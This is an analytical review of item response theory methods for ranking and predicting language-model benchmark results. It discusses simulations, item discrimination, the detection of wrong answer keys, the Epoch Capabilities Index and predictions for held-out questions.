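Kang generated the answers from a 2PL model and then fitted a 2PL model to them, so IRT was very unlikely to do worse than averaging. Kang replies that this is a "correctly specified simulation", not a tautology. Both methods receive the same data, and the true ranking is known only for simulated data. Kang also concedes that the design deliberately favours methods that can model difficulty, because the aim was to test whether averages fail when systems take tasks of unequal difficulty.

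The reply successfully defends the finding that averages can fail, because K and L would get different averages under any model in which some items are harder than others, whatever the shape of the curves. Jo and Wilson stress that ability is not the same as accuracy, but defining the true ranking by ability doesn't put averages at a disadvantage. Under a 2PL with positive discriminations, ability and expected accuracy over the full set of tasks give the same order.

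The reply is much weaker as a defence of the 2PL's near-perfect correlations. Real models have strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks that the simulated systems lack. Suppose a system attempts each of three tasks of known difficulty 100 times, with an even chance of success each time. If only ability and difficulty determine its chances, the standard error of its estimated ability is about 0.12. If its particular strengths and weaknesses raise or lower its effective ability by 0.5 on a typical task, they alone contribute an error of 0.29, and further attempts at the same three tasks can't reduce it.

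The gaps in Kang's data also depend on task difficulty and never on how well the system did. If a developer ran a model on ten benchmarks and published only the five on which it did best relative to its ability, then with peculiar strengths of the same size, those five would overstate its ability by nearly 0.4 on average. IRT would not correct the inflated estimate.

Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) showed in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies* how much such choices can affect results. They invented a prediction method with no expected advantage and used questionable research practices to make it look better than established ones. Kang's study shows no sign of bad practice, but it compares IRT only with the plain average. Comparing systems task by task, or using the ranking method of Himmi and colleagues, might have closed much of the gap. The choice of curves also matters. When Sijtsma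 and colleagues used curves that the 2PL can't reproduce, the plain sum score beat the 2PL.

### Few models and many questions

Kang's simulations had about ten systems, a handful of tasks and hundreds of attempts at each, whereas a typical benchmark has hundreds or thousands of questions and one answer per model to each. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied the typical case in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They took item properties and distributions of ability from six widely used language-model benchmarks, simulated response matrices under three IRT models, and compared four ways of estimating the parameters across 18,000 conditions.

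Two of the four methods, marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo (which draws many plausible sets of parameters), are classical. They could become too slow or computationally demanding for large benchmarks. The methods that could run on benchmarks that large, such as variational inference and a neural network, could give unreliable estimates of item properties and unreliable rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

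Clustered abilities are a problem because they leave parts of the scale empty. If half the models have abilities near −1 and the rest near 2, their answers show little about how an item's curve rises in between. According to the survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), the results of Jiang and colleagues do not establish what happens when questions depend on several abilities.

Repeated attempts explain how Kang got near-perfect recovery from about ten systems, which seems to conflict with these findings. With repeated attempts, a few systems are enough as long as ability and item properties fully determine the chance of success.

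*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports an attempt to fit a 2PL to real results from 15 models, far fewer than the 200 or so test-takers that psychometricians usually recommend. The fit had not converged after two million function evaluations, and it produced abilities from −15.9 to 11.1 and difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2. A Rasch model did converge and left the ranking of the models unchanged. The ranking from the failed 2PL still correlated at 0.986 with the original, so a plausible ranking does not prove that the item properties estimated with it are sound.

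### Using answer probabilities

More information from each model can partly make up for a shortage of models. On a multiple-choice question, many language models assign a probability to every option. Marking the answer right or wrong discards most of this information. A model scores 1 whether it gives the right option a probability of 0.95 or 0.40, as long as every other option has a lower probability.

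Takayama and Shimizu, in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, keep the probabilities where they are available and use ordinary marks elsewhere. Their fractional-response method fits a 2PL in the usual way but lets an answer be any number from 0 to 1. It assumes that a model's probability and its mark have the same expected value on each item. A probability then can't vary more than a mark does. If q lies between 0 and 1 and has mean P, then q² is never larger than q, so

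variance(q) = mean(q²) − P² ≤ P − P² = P(1 − P),

and P(1 − P) is the variance of a right-or-wrong mark.

For a question that a model has an even chance of answering correctly, Takayama and Shimizu assumed a variance of 0.012 for probabilities and 0.25 for marks, so one probability gave about as much information as 20 marks. They based this on earlier measurements of how much models' probabilities fluctuate between runs, but those measurements leave out each model's particular strengths and weaknesses, which recur in every run.

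Most of the simulations used 100 items with discriminations from 0.5 to 2, and had each model answer every item five times. Estimates of abilities and item properties were most accurate with probabilities alone and least accurate with marks alone. Adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with marks made the item estimates slightly more accurate than adding 100 more models with marks did. The ability estimates for the original 100 models improved little, because those models' answers had not changed.

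Adding models with marks to 100 models with probabilities at first made the item estimates worse, because the method gives both kinds of answer equal weight. Similarly, a plain average of two measurements with variances of 1 and 20 has a variance of 21/4, or about 5, which is worse than using the first measurement alone.

Takayama and Shimizu then applied the method to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. They combined probabilities for 6,487 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard with marks for 79 models from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project. For the 22 models in both sources, with the item properties held fixed, the typical standard error of an ability estimate was 0.13 from probabilities alone, 0.50 from marks alone and 0.18 from both together.

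However, abilities estimated from the marks tended to be higher than those estimated from the probabilities, so the assumption that marks and probabilities have equal expected values looks doubtful. One likely reason is that HELM has models give their most probable answer. A model that always assigns 0.6 to the right option has an average probability of 0.6 but gets every question right. When Takayama and Shimizu replaced the leaderboard's probabilities with marks for the most probable option, the accuracy came much closer to HELM's.

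Probabilities do not always help in practice, either. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compares how well IRT models predict held-out answers when fitted to right-or-wrong marks and when fitted to option probabilities. The marks gave better predictions under both estimation methods tried, perhaps because the probabilities were noisy and poorly calibrated.

### Whether real models behave like simulated ones

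A simulation shows how well a method works if the model that generated the data is true, but only real results can show whether that model is true. The MMLU data differ greatly from the simulated data. Of the 14,042 MMLU questions, 3,697 had an estimated discrimination of zero, the lowest value the method allows, while no question in the main simulations had a discrimination below 0.5.

The other difference concerns the assumption of a single ability. In a separate simulation in which one ability determined every probability exactly, a single statistical dimension accounted for all the variation the items shared. On MMLU, the leading dimension accounted for 64% in high school psychology and only 21% in high school mathematics. The mathematics figure may be low partly because the questions were too hard for most of these models, which left little variation in ability to measure.

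*Zipbench* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. It ran 20 language models repeatedly on four benchmarks to estimate each model's chance of success on every item. Apart from noise, a single ordering of the items from easy to hard fitted all 20 models, as one would expect if the answers depended on a single ability. But the models differed widely in ability, and such differences can hide individual strengths and weaknesses that would decide which of two nearly equal models ranks higher.

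## Reanalyses of real benchmark results, question by question

Real response matrices can show how much a benchmark's items differ in discrimination, and how often IRT puts models in a different order from accuracy. In 2021 Pedro Rodriguez and colleagues asked what such differences should mean for leaderboards, in a paper titled *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*. They used a four-parameter model (4PL), which adds to the 3PL a ceiling d on the chance of success:

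P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A low ceiling means that even a very strong model will often fail the item. Rodriguez and colleagues used the ceiling to filter out unsolvable items, as Land and Bikel describe in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026). Later reanalyses cover far more items, and some cover more than a hundred models.

### How much discriminations differ

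Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 language models to 5,255 items in eight safety benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but OR-Bench-Hard tests whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful, and TruthfulQA tests whether it answers truthfully. They fitted a 2PL model to each benchmark and found that item discriminations varied about tenfold within every one.

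The formula (mean of a)² / (mean of a²) gives a rough estimate of the share of information that equal weights keep. If discriminations spread evenly from 0.2 to 2, equal weights keep 82% of the information. If they spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over the same range, so that half lie below 0.63, equal weights keep 71%. A tester using equal weights would need 22% more items for the same precision in the first case and 41% more in the second. This calculation assumes that the fitted discriminations are exact, so it overstates what a tester could gain from unequal weights in practice.

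Part of the tenfold range must be noise. If every item had a true discrimination of 1, estimates from 170 models would mostly fall between 0.6 and 1.4 for items of medium difficulty, and would scatter more widely for very easy or very hard items. But noise alone probably doesn't explain the whole range. Adding a separate discrimination for each item always improves the fit a little, and if the true discriminations were equal, it would raise twice the log-likelihood by about 1 per item. The fit statistics that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report imply a rise of between 2.6 and 5.7 per item, and they reject equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks.

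Whether the improvement justifies the extra parameters depends on the criterion. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty of 2 points per parameter, and the 2PL scores better on all eight benchmarks. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds about 5.1 points per parameter with 170 models, and the Rasch model scores better on seven. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the BIC result to its heavy penalty and use the 2PL. They are probably right that the items differ in discrimination, but the BIC result suggests that 170 models provide little evidence about the discrimination of each item.

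CTT's own statistic also suggests that items differ greatly. Land and Bikel gave 114 models 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, all with a fixed set of options. They removed items they could not use, mostly because every model gave the same answer. For each remaining item, they correlated success with accuracy on the other items in its group. The correlation was 0.2 or less for 15% of these items. The share was 1% among the hardest competition mathematics problems and 59% among the easiest safety items in RM-Bench, a test of how well models judge other models' responses. Correlations on such easy items are low partly because nearly every model succeeds.

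In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to fit a 4PL to the answers of 12 models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Twelve answers are far too few to estimate four properties of a single item reliably, so only the averages for whole benchmarks deserve much attention. Six of the 11 benchmarks show the pattern.

| Benchmark | Rank by average difficulty | Rank by average discrimination |
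|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA (university-level theorems) | 1 | 10 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (factual knowledge) | 2 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 3 | 11 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 4 | 1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8 | 2 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 11 | 8 |

Across all 11 benchmarks, the rank correlation between difficulty and discrimination is exactly zero, so giving extra weight to the harder benchmarks would not have favoured the more discriminating ones.

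### Negative discrimination and wrong answer keys

A question with a wrong answer key often has negative discrimination, because weak models sometimes match the key by guessing while strong ones pick the true answer. Vidal's conference talk *Stop Evaluating Models Like It's the 50s* (2026) gives the example of a question that asked for a number of passengers. The key was 583, the number of people killed, including crew, so a model that read the question carefully would be marked wrong.

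Vidal recommends listing the questions whose discrimination is significantly below zero, then checking each one and its answer key by hand. This works only if the fitting method allows negative values. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a prior that keeps every discrimination positive, so a question with negative discrimination in their data would look merely uninformative.

Land and Bikel tested the idea on a large scale with a variant of the 4PL. They estimated each model's ability from items that behaved normally, then fitted two curves to every item. The first has a ceiling of 1, so the chance of matching the key rises with ability, while the second has a ceiling of 0, so the chance falls from the guessing rate towards zero as ability rises. They flagged the 874 of 19,164 items (about 5%) that the falling curve fitted better.

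To find out how many of these were faulty, they had GPT-5.4 judge each item after reading arguments from models that agreed with the answer key and from models that disagreed. It judged 81% of the flagged items to be either mislabelled or disputable (having no single best answer), compared with 3% of the unflagged items. The table compares this method with simpler ways of ranking items by suspicion. The first two columns of figures leave out disputable items, and the last counts them as faulty.

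| Items ranked by | Mislabelled in top 100 | Mislabelled in top 200 | Mislabelled or disputable in top 874 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling curve against rising curve | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Failures among the ten strongest models | 89% | 92% | 79% |
| Low correlation with the other items | 98% | 88% | 67% |
| Low discrimination in a 2PL | 95% | 73% | 71% |
| Failures among all models | 80% | 74% | 66% |

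The correlation in the third row is the item-total correlation from CTT, and the first hundred questions it flagged were as accurate a list of bad keys as the first hundred from the two-curve method. Finding bad keys therefore requires item-level results but not necessarily IRT. The two-curve method's extra complexity is useful further down the list, after a reviewer has gone through the obvious cases.

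GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, so its verdicts were not fully independent of the answers used to flag the items. Removing its answers barely changed the ranking, although other strong models may share its mistakes. Land and Bikel also reviewed by hand the items where the two curves differed most. They found that GPT-5.4 detected many errors but sometimes agreed with the key on items that were disputable.

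Land and Bikel assumed that all the answer keys in GPQA Diamond were correct, because experts had written and checked the questions. Their method still flagged six of the 165 questions in their fit, probably because weak models answered almost at random while strong ones chose the same attractive wrong option. A wrong key would produce the same pattern in the response data, so a flag is a reason to check a question but not to change its key.

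Land and Bikel left 27 items out of the fit because all the ordinary language models got them wrong. On inspection, 22 were mislabelled and the other five were disputable. On these benchmarks, an item that every model got wrong was more likely to have a faulty answer key than to be hard. This may not hold for a benchmark designed to be too hard for current models.

Many errors came from how developers built the benchmarks. One part of RM-Bench pairs a very short response, labeled as better, with a detailed response that contains a planted error. For one programming request, the short response only repeated the task and contained no code, so most people would prefer the flawed program. The method flagged 32% of the items in that part, but fewer than 1% of the school mathematics questions from GSM8K. One faulty GSM8K question asks how many apples two people eat in 30 days if each eats four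 a day. The answer key was 150, and the correct answer, 240, was not among the options.

Detection needs a reasonably large group of models. With 57 models instead of 114, the share of mislabelled items among the top hundred was still 97%. It fell to 90% with 29 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

When a key is wrong, a plain total also gives credit to models that reproduce the error. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B is a reward model, which scores responses and is often used to train other models. It agreed with the key on 78% of the flagged preference items, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it to them.

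### Whether IRT changes the ranking

There is much less evidence on rankings than on items. Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on eight simple language and reasoning tasks, asking each question in 20 wordings. The rankings by accuracy and by IRT ability were mostly the same, but IRT separated some models whose accuracy was close, and it did so with fewer questions.

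Greater separation is only partly an advantage, because the ability scale stretches differences near the top. A wider gap is useful only if it is also wider relative to its margin of error.

The wording of the questions also affected how the models ranked. With the original wording of a task about judging causes, one Qwen model and one Gemma model each scored higher than a larger model from the same family. Averaging over the 20 wordings reversed both results. For some tasks and models, accuracy on the original wording differed by as much as 15 percentage points from the average over rewordings. A tester worried about a ranking might therefore do better to vary the wording than to change the scoring formula.

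In a more dramatic example from Vidal's talk, Claude Opus 4.1 got 245 of 337 questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 247 of the same questions right, yet Gemini's fitted ability was almost one standard deviation higher. Vidal attributes the gap to Gemini answering harder questions correctly. But under the 2PL that he describes, a question's difficulty doesn't affect its weight when both models answer the same questions. Gemini's right answers must have been on more discriminating questions, which may also have been harder. We can't tell from a single pair chosen for a talk how common such gaps are.

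Choosing some items and dropping the rest is an extreme kind of weighting, with weights of 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues compared benchmark rankings with an outside standard, the rankings from two public "arenas" where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the proportion of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the proportion they put in the opposite order.

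| Items used | Agreement with people, all models | Agreement with people, strong models only |
|---|---|---|
| All 41,871 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 at random | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 most discriminating | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 most informative | 0.69 | 0.90 |

The most discriminating items separated weak models from strong ones, but they were of little use for ranking the strong models, which passed nearly all of them and so got practically the same score. An item's information depends on both its discrimination and how close its difficulty is to the ability of the models being compared.

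The jump from 0.24 to 0.90 is the largest change of ranking in any of these studies, but it is fragile because it comes from only seven strong models. Of their 21 pairs, 13 were in the right order with all the items and 20 with the selected ones. Two older benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag, make up 58% of the full pool, so the selection may have helped mainly by changing the mix of subjects. A tester could change the mix without IRT, for example by averaging the 11 benchmark scores.

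### A score and its theory of capability

Jo and Wilson focus more on what each score means than on which one is right. They start with an algorithm for detecting a rare disease. Everyone agrees on its purpose, so it is easy to see that accuracy is a bad measure. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, an algorithm that never detects it is 99% accurate. General-purpose language models have no single agreed purpose, so Jo and Wilson think any statement about a model's capability presupposes a theory of what being capable means. When the score is an average, capability means performance on a particular set of items, whereas in IRT it means a position on a scale that the items define.

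They also fitted models that divide capability into skills, such as spelling and social reasoning, using a diagram to specify which tasks need which skills. With one diagram, they attributed poor movie recommendations to weak social reasoning. With another, they also allowed weak world knowledge as an explanation, and the estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher. Both models were fitted to the same answers, so the difference came entirely from the analyst's assumptions.

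Jo and Wilson consider two objections. One is that benchmarks are engineering tools for quick comparisons, and a simple average is good enough if it agrees with developers' experience. They reply that this use is legitimate but still involves assumptions about which differences are noise, and that stating those assumptions need not slow anyone down. This seems right, especially since people often later cite quick engineering scores as evidence of scientific progress.

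The other objection is that benchmarks should predict real outcomes, such as failures in use or user satisfaction, whether or not anyone can interpret the score. Jo and Wilson answer that prediction and interpretation are complementary, because an explicit theory clarifies what is being predicted. This answer understates the objection, because a user has little practical reason to choose between two theories that lead to the same ranking and predictions. In Jo and Wilson's own data, the rankings by accuracy and IRT mostly agreed.

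### Whether fitted weights are stable

The case for weighting items by discrimination assumes that items that discriminate well in one group of models will also do so in another. To test this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models in half and fitted a 2PL to each half. They then picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half and checked their discrimination in the other. On average, these items kept only 28% of their discrimination on the safety benchmark AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench.

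The cause is a selection effect. With few models, there will by chance be some items that every stronger model gets right and every weaker one gets wrong. The best-fitting curve for such an item is a vertical step, so its estimated discrimination grows without limit. The items with the highest estimates therefore include many of these chance results. A prior that pulls extreme values towards the middle raised the retained share to 68% and 76%. Anyone who weights items by discrimination should use such a prior, though the largest weights will still be somewhat too large.

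Zhou and colleagues' neural network seems more stable, because discriminations estimated from random subsets of the items correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 with those from the full set. But every estimate used the same 12 models, so this check doesn't show whether an item would have the same discrimination with other models.

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) ran a harsher test using translated benchmarks, in which each question appears in several languages. They tested 102 language models on school mathematics problems (MGSM) in 11 languages and 103 on multiple-choice questions from six subject areas (Global MMLU) in seven languages. They fitted the Rasch model, the 2PL and the 3PL separately to each language and subject area, which gave 159 fitted models.

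| 2PL item property | Average correlation between two languages, MGSM | Agreement across 11 languages, MGSM | Agreement across 7 languages, Global MMLU subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.42 to 0.64 |
| Discrimination | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.32 |
| Value expected from unrelated rankings | 0 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The agreement figures are Kendall's W, which is 1 if every language ranks the items identically. Difficulty rankings agree moderately well across languages, while discrimination rankings agree barely better than chance. Random error could produce the same pattern, since discrimination is harder to estimate, but Dhar and colleagues report strong agreement between two halves of the models within a language. If they are right, most of the instability comes from translation.

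Even an item's difficulty often shifts in translation. Dhar and colleagues used the items with the most stable ranks to align each language's difficulty scale with English, then tested whether each remaining item had become easier or harder relative to the overall change for that language. On average, 48% of the tested mathematics items had shifted significantly, as had 32% of the Global MMLU items, with a high of 69% for Swahili. Items in science and medicine were more stable than those in business, the humanities and social science. Psychometricians call such shifts differential item functioning. Because of them, a translated item should have its own calibration.

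Dhar and colleagues also kept the most informative half of the items and checked whether the ranking of held-out models matched their ranking on the full set. On Global MMLU, the typical rank correlation was 1.00 for items chosen with the Rasch model, 0.83 with the 2PL and 0.69 with the 3PL, while random items gave about 0.7. On the mathematics problems, all the methods did about equally well. The full-set ranking is based on plain accuracy, which favours methods that ignore discrimination. The result shows that using discriminations can change a ranking considerably, but it doesn't prove that the 2PL's ranking is wrong. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the largest models might behave differently.

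### Signs of more than one ability

If success depends on several abilities, an item can have low discrimination because it measures something the other items don't. Success on the eight safety benchmarks does depend on several. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on every benchmark and looked for common factors. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three 77%. They interpret the three as strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. A separate analysis of the individual items supported at least two abilities but was less clear about a third.

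Models that do well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones, so averaging the two scores cancels much of what each measures. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the sign of OR-Bench-Hard before averaging all eight benchmarks, the correlation between the ranking from 25 random items and the full ranking rose from 0.65 to 0.82. None of their methods for choosing better items produced as large a gain.

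The reversed average is easier to measure, but it rewards models for refusing harmless requests, so it scores strictness, which few people would call safety. A formula for weighting items cannot determine how many needless refusals are worth accepting to prevent one harm.

Land and Bikel found a milder split. The six reward models in their group did better than their overall ability implied on tests of which response people would prefer, and worse on factual mathematics questions. The deviations were typically between 0.2 and 0.5 on the ability scale, which is small compared with the range from weak to strong models but large enough to reorder models of similar ability.

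### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known scale of this kind for AI models uses no item-level data at all. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Ho and colleagues set out the method behind it, in which a model's accuracy on a benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve as a 2PL item:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

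Here C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The fitted values are those that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the published ones. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index uses rescaled values, which are easier to read.

This approach needs only the averages that developers already publish. Ho and colleagues chose it because item-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks and they wanted a wide range of tasks. They acknowledge that if someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves, the index counts it about twice, although no answer has changed. The fit also gives each score the same influence, whether it averages over 198 questions, as in GPQA Diamond, or roughly 16,000, as in MMLU.

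The slope of accuracy against ability also loses information, because it combines how well the items discriminate with how spread out their difficulties are. Item-level data would separate the two. Suppose one benchmark consists of Rasch items of difficulty 0, and another has equal numbers of Rasch items of difficulty −3, 0 and 3. Between abilities −1 and 1, accuracy rises from 27% to 73% on the first benchmark but only from 39% to 61% on the second. The second has a gentler slope because its difficulties are more spread out, although its items discriminate equally well.

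Averages also hide wrong answer keys. If 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, its practical ceiling is near 95%. The curve above rises to 100%, so an analyst who uses it will mistake the missing points for difficulty. With results for each question, the analyst could find the questions with wrong keys and remove them.

The index assumes a single capability, and its prediction errors show where that assumption fails. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Several Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. According to Ho and colleagues, a separate analysis of nearly the same data found two main components. One resembles their capability score, and the other, nicknamed "Claudiness", combines strong programming with weaker vision and mathematics. Even so, the single number explained an average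 of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

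## Experiments that predict answers to held-out questions

A scale that fits old answers well may still predict new ones badly. Researchers test this by hiding part of the response matrix, fitting a model to the rest and comparing its predictions with the hidden answers. Prediction is easiest for calibrated items, harder for new items of the same kind and hardest for new items of another kind.

### Questions that other models have answered

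For *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected the answers of 172 language models to 217,268 questions from 22 datasets. In their easiest test, they hid a random fifth of the answers, so each question still had answers from other models. A Rasch model with one ability per language model predicted the hidden answers with an AUC of 0.83. Giving each language model a separate ability for each dataset raised the AUC to 0.87. The 2PL and 3PL did no better than the Rasch model, probably because most of the datasets had answers from fewer than 100 language models.

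Truong and colleagues then compared IRT with the plain average for one language model at a time. They scored a model on 50 random questions and predicted its results on 50 others, repeating this 100 times with ten models. The Rasch predictions had an average AUC of 0.78, and those from the plain average had 0.50. They conclude that the average depends heavily on which questions are drawn, while the Rasch score generalises.

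These numbers don't support that conclusion. The plain average gives every question the same predicted chance of success, so its AUC would be 0.5 however many questions it came from. The Rasch model's AUC of 0.78 doesn't depend on the estimated ability either. For a single model, the predicted chance of success falls as difficulty rises, whatever the ability is, so the ability can't change the order of the questions, and the AUC would stay the same if coin tosses replaced the model's 50 answers. The whole advantage comes from the difficulties, which are estimated from the other models' answers. If every model had answered every question, the proportion correct, which is CTT's measure of difficulty, would put the questions in the same order. The experiment is good evidence for using the columns of the matrix but weak evidence that doing so requires IRT.

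The ability estimate matters when the new questions are harder or easier overall than the old ones. Truong and colleagues also scored models on sets of 100 questions drawn from either the easy or the hard part of a dataset. On the three datasets they show, the plain averages formed one cluster for easy sets and another for hard sets. Neither cluster included the model's result on the whole dataset, but the range of IRT estimates did.

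### Whole tasks that the tested model has not taken

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage et al., 2026) examines how well a model's answers to a few items from some tasks predict its accuracy on other tasks. It introduces the Wide-scale Item Level Dataset (WILD), in which each of 65 models answered all 109,564 items from 163 tasks, including school mathematics, programming, law and chemistry.

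In each of 20 repetitions, they randomly chose 55 models for calibration and ten for testing. The main experiment then had three steps.

1. Estimate the properties of the items in every task from the answers of the 55 models.
2. Give a tested model a few items from 16 of the tasks and estimate its abilities from its answers.
3. Use those abilities and the item properties to predict its chance of success on 128 items from each of 112 other tasks, and average the chances within each task.

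The error for a task is the gap between the predicted average and the model's actual accuracy on the 128 items.

Their IRT model extends the 2PL to three abilities:

log-odds of success = a(θ₀ + k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − b).

The general ability θ₀ counts equally on every item, while k₁ and k₂ set how much an item depends on each of the other two abilities. A single factor explained almost 70% of the variance in the data, so the fitting procedure favours solutions in which θ₀ alone predicts well. This keeps the estimates steady when a model has answered only a few items. After each answer, the software picks the item that should most reduce the uncertainty about the tasks it has to predict.

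After 16 items, the average error on the 112 tasks was below 7 percentage points, and after 128 items it was below 6. Some of this error is unavoidable, because a model that averages 70% on a task will typically score about 3 points above or below that on 128 random items.

The extra abilities helped most with Qwen2-Math-7B, a model trained for mathematics. It was the hardest model to predict, and its prediction error fell sharply when Krumdick and colleagues replaced a single ability with three. In a small additional test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on eight held-out tasks, the predictions did not become noticeably worse when the model reasoned at length before answering. Choosing cheap items where possible also saved money by cutting 85% of the text that a model had to process to reach an error of 7 points.

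The 112 tasks were new only to the tested model. All 55 calibration models had already answered the items in them, so the method could not have forecast results for a newly written task. If all 55 models had failed an item, or all had solved it, Krumdick and colleagues predicted the same result for the tested model. That works for a model much like the others but not for a much stronger one.

The error is also measured on task averages rather than single answers, so a small error doesn't show that the method can predict which items a model will fail.

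Within a single task, the plain average does reasonably well compared with IRT. After 16 items, its error on other items from the task was 8.5 points, compared with 5.5 for the IRT model with three abilities. After 128 items, the errors were 4.1 and 3.4. This version of the average leans towards the other models' results when there are few answers, and the IRT model also had the advantage of choosing its items. A model has no average on a task it hasn't taken, so Krumdick and colleagues used the average of the 55 other models as the baseline there, which gives all ten tested models the same forecast. IRT did better, as should any method that takes into account whether the tested model is strong or weak. None of their simple baselines adjusted the task's average for how well the tested model had done elsewhere.

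Ridge regression, an ordinary statistical method that involves no abilities or difficulties, was a stronger competitor. For each held-out task, it uses the 55 models' results to estimate how answers to the chosen items relate to accuracy on the task, then applies that relation to the tested model. IRT had the smaller error with few items, but regression overtook it at 1,024 items when the tester chose all the items in advance. Krumdick and colleagues call the regression somewhat privileged, because it fits a new equation for each task, while IRT has to describe a model by the same three numbers on every task. But both methods need the same data, so a tester who can run a thousand items has little reason not to use regression.

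### Difficulty from the text of a question

When no model has answered a question, its text is the obvious place to look for signs of difficulty. Truong and colleagues use the question's embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Theirs comes from the model Llama-3-8B and contains 4,096 numbers, e₁ to e₄₀₉₆. In the Rasch model they replace the separate difficulty of each item with a weighted sum,

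b = w₀ + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆e₄₀₉₆,

and find the weights that make the known answers most probable. For a new question, the software computes the embedding, applies the weights and gets a difficulty without a single answer. They call this amortized calibration, since the cost of finding the weights is spread over all later questions. Psychometricians have long had a similar method, the linear logistic test model, which builds an item's difficulty from a few features that people have defined.

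Truong and colleagues fitted one set of weights for each dataset and another for all 22 together. The predicted difficulties explained the answers to held-out questions about as well as difficulties estimated in the usual way. Embeddings from a different language model gave similar results.

This is encouraging, but the AUC in the comparison pools the answers of many models, so it partly measures how well the predictions separate strong models from weak ones. Much less accurate difficulty estimates might lower it only slightly. The match was also close on the questions used for fitting, but this is weak evidence because 13 of the 22 datasets have fewer questions than weights, and a weighted sum with so many terms can reproduce almost any set of difficulties.

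They also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. It wrote 64 candidates each time, and the software kept the one whose predicted difficulty was closest to the request. The typical gap was 0.12 to 0.15 on the ability scale. But this gap doesn't measure how hard the questions actually are for models, and the training had used the same predictor to reward questions close to the requested difficulty. A more independent check used 2,000 generated questions in the style of AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. For eight models not used in the calibration, abilities estimated from the generated questions correlated at about 0.81 with abilities estimated from the original ones. The new questions can therefore rank models roughly as the old ones do, but the correlation doesn't show whether each question has the requested difficulty.

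### From one kind of question to another

In *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, Shang, Tang and He tested separately how well predictions rank models and how well they rank questions. They used 11 of the same datasets, which they call scenarios, with between 436 and 29,407 questions each. Within each scenario, they trained on four fifths of the questions and predicted the answers to the rest. They then calculated two kinds of AUC. The question-wise AUC measures how well the predictions for a single question separate the models that solve it from those that fail. The model-wise AUC measures how well the predictions for a single model separate the questions it solves from those it fails.

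The plain average can't rank questions for a model, so Shang, Tang and He used it as a baseline only on the question-wise measure.

Their own method gives each question several features in place of a single difficulty:

log-odds of success = α + u₁f₁ + u₂f₂ + … + uᵣfᵣ.

Here α is the model's general level in the scenario, the f's are features of the question, and the u's are the model's strengths on those features. The paper first estimates all of these from the answers to the training questions. It then trains a neural network to predict a question's features from its embedding, so that a new question's features can be estimated from its text alone. Because models can have different strengths, the questions that are hardest for one model need not be hardest for another, as they would be if each question had only a single difficulty.

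Within a scenario, the method ranked both models and questions well. On the question-wise measure, it consistently beat the plain average and the text-based Rasch model of Truong and colleagues. Each of those baselines puts the models in the same order for every question, and on a complete table their orders match. Beating them therefore means that the text helps predict which models are good at which questions. However, the abilities and features may not be necessary. Shang, Tang and He also fitted a separate regression for each model, predicting its answers directly from the embedding, and which method ranked models better varied with the scenario.

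They then trained on one scenario and predicted another. The ranking of models carried over to some extent, most clearly after training on bAbI, which contains simple reasoning exercises, or on WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge. The general level α could account for much of this, because models that do well in one scenario tend to do well in another. A plain average from the first scenario would have captured that too. The ranking of questions mostly didn't carry over, and the model-wise AUC fell towards 0.5.

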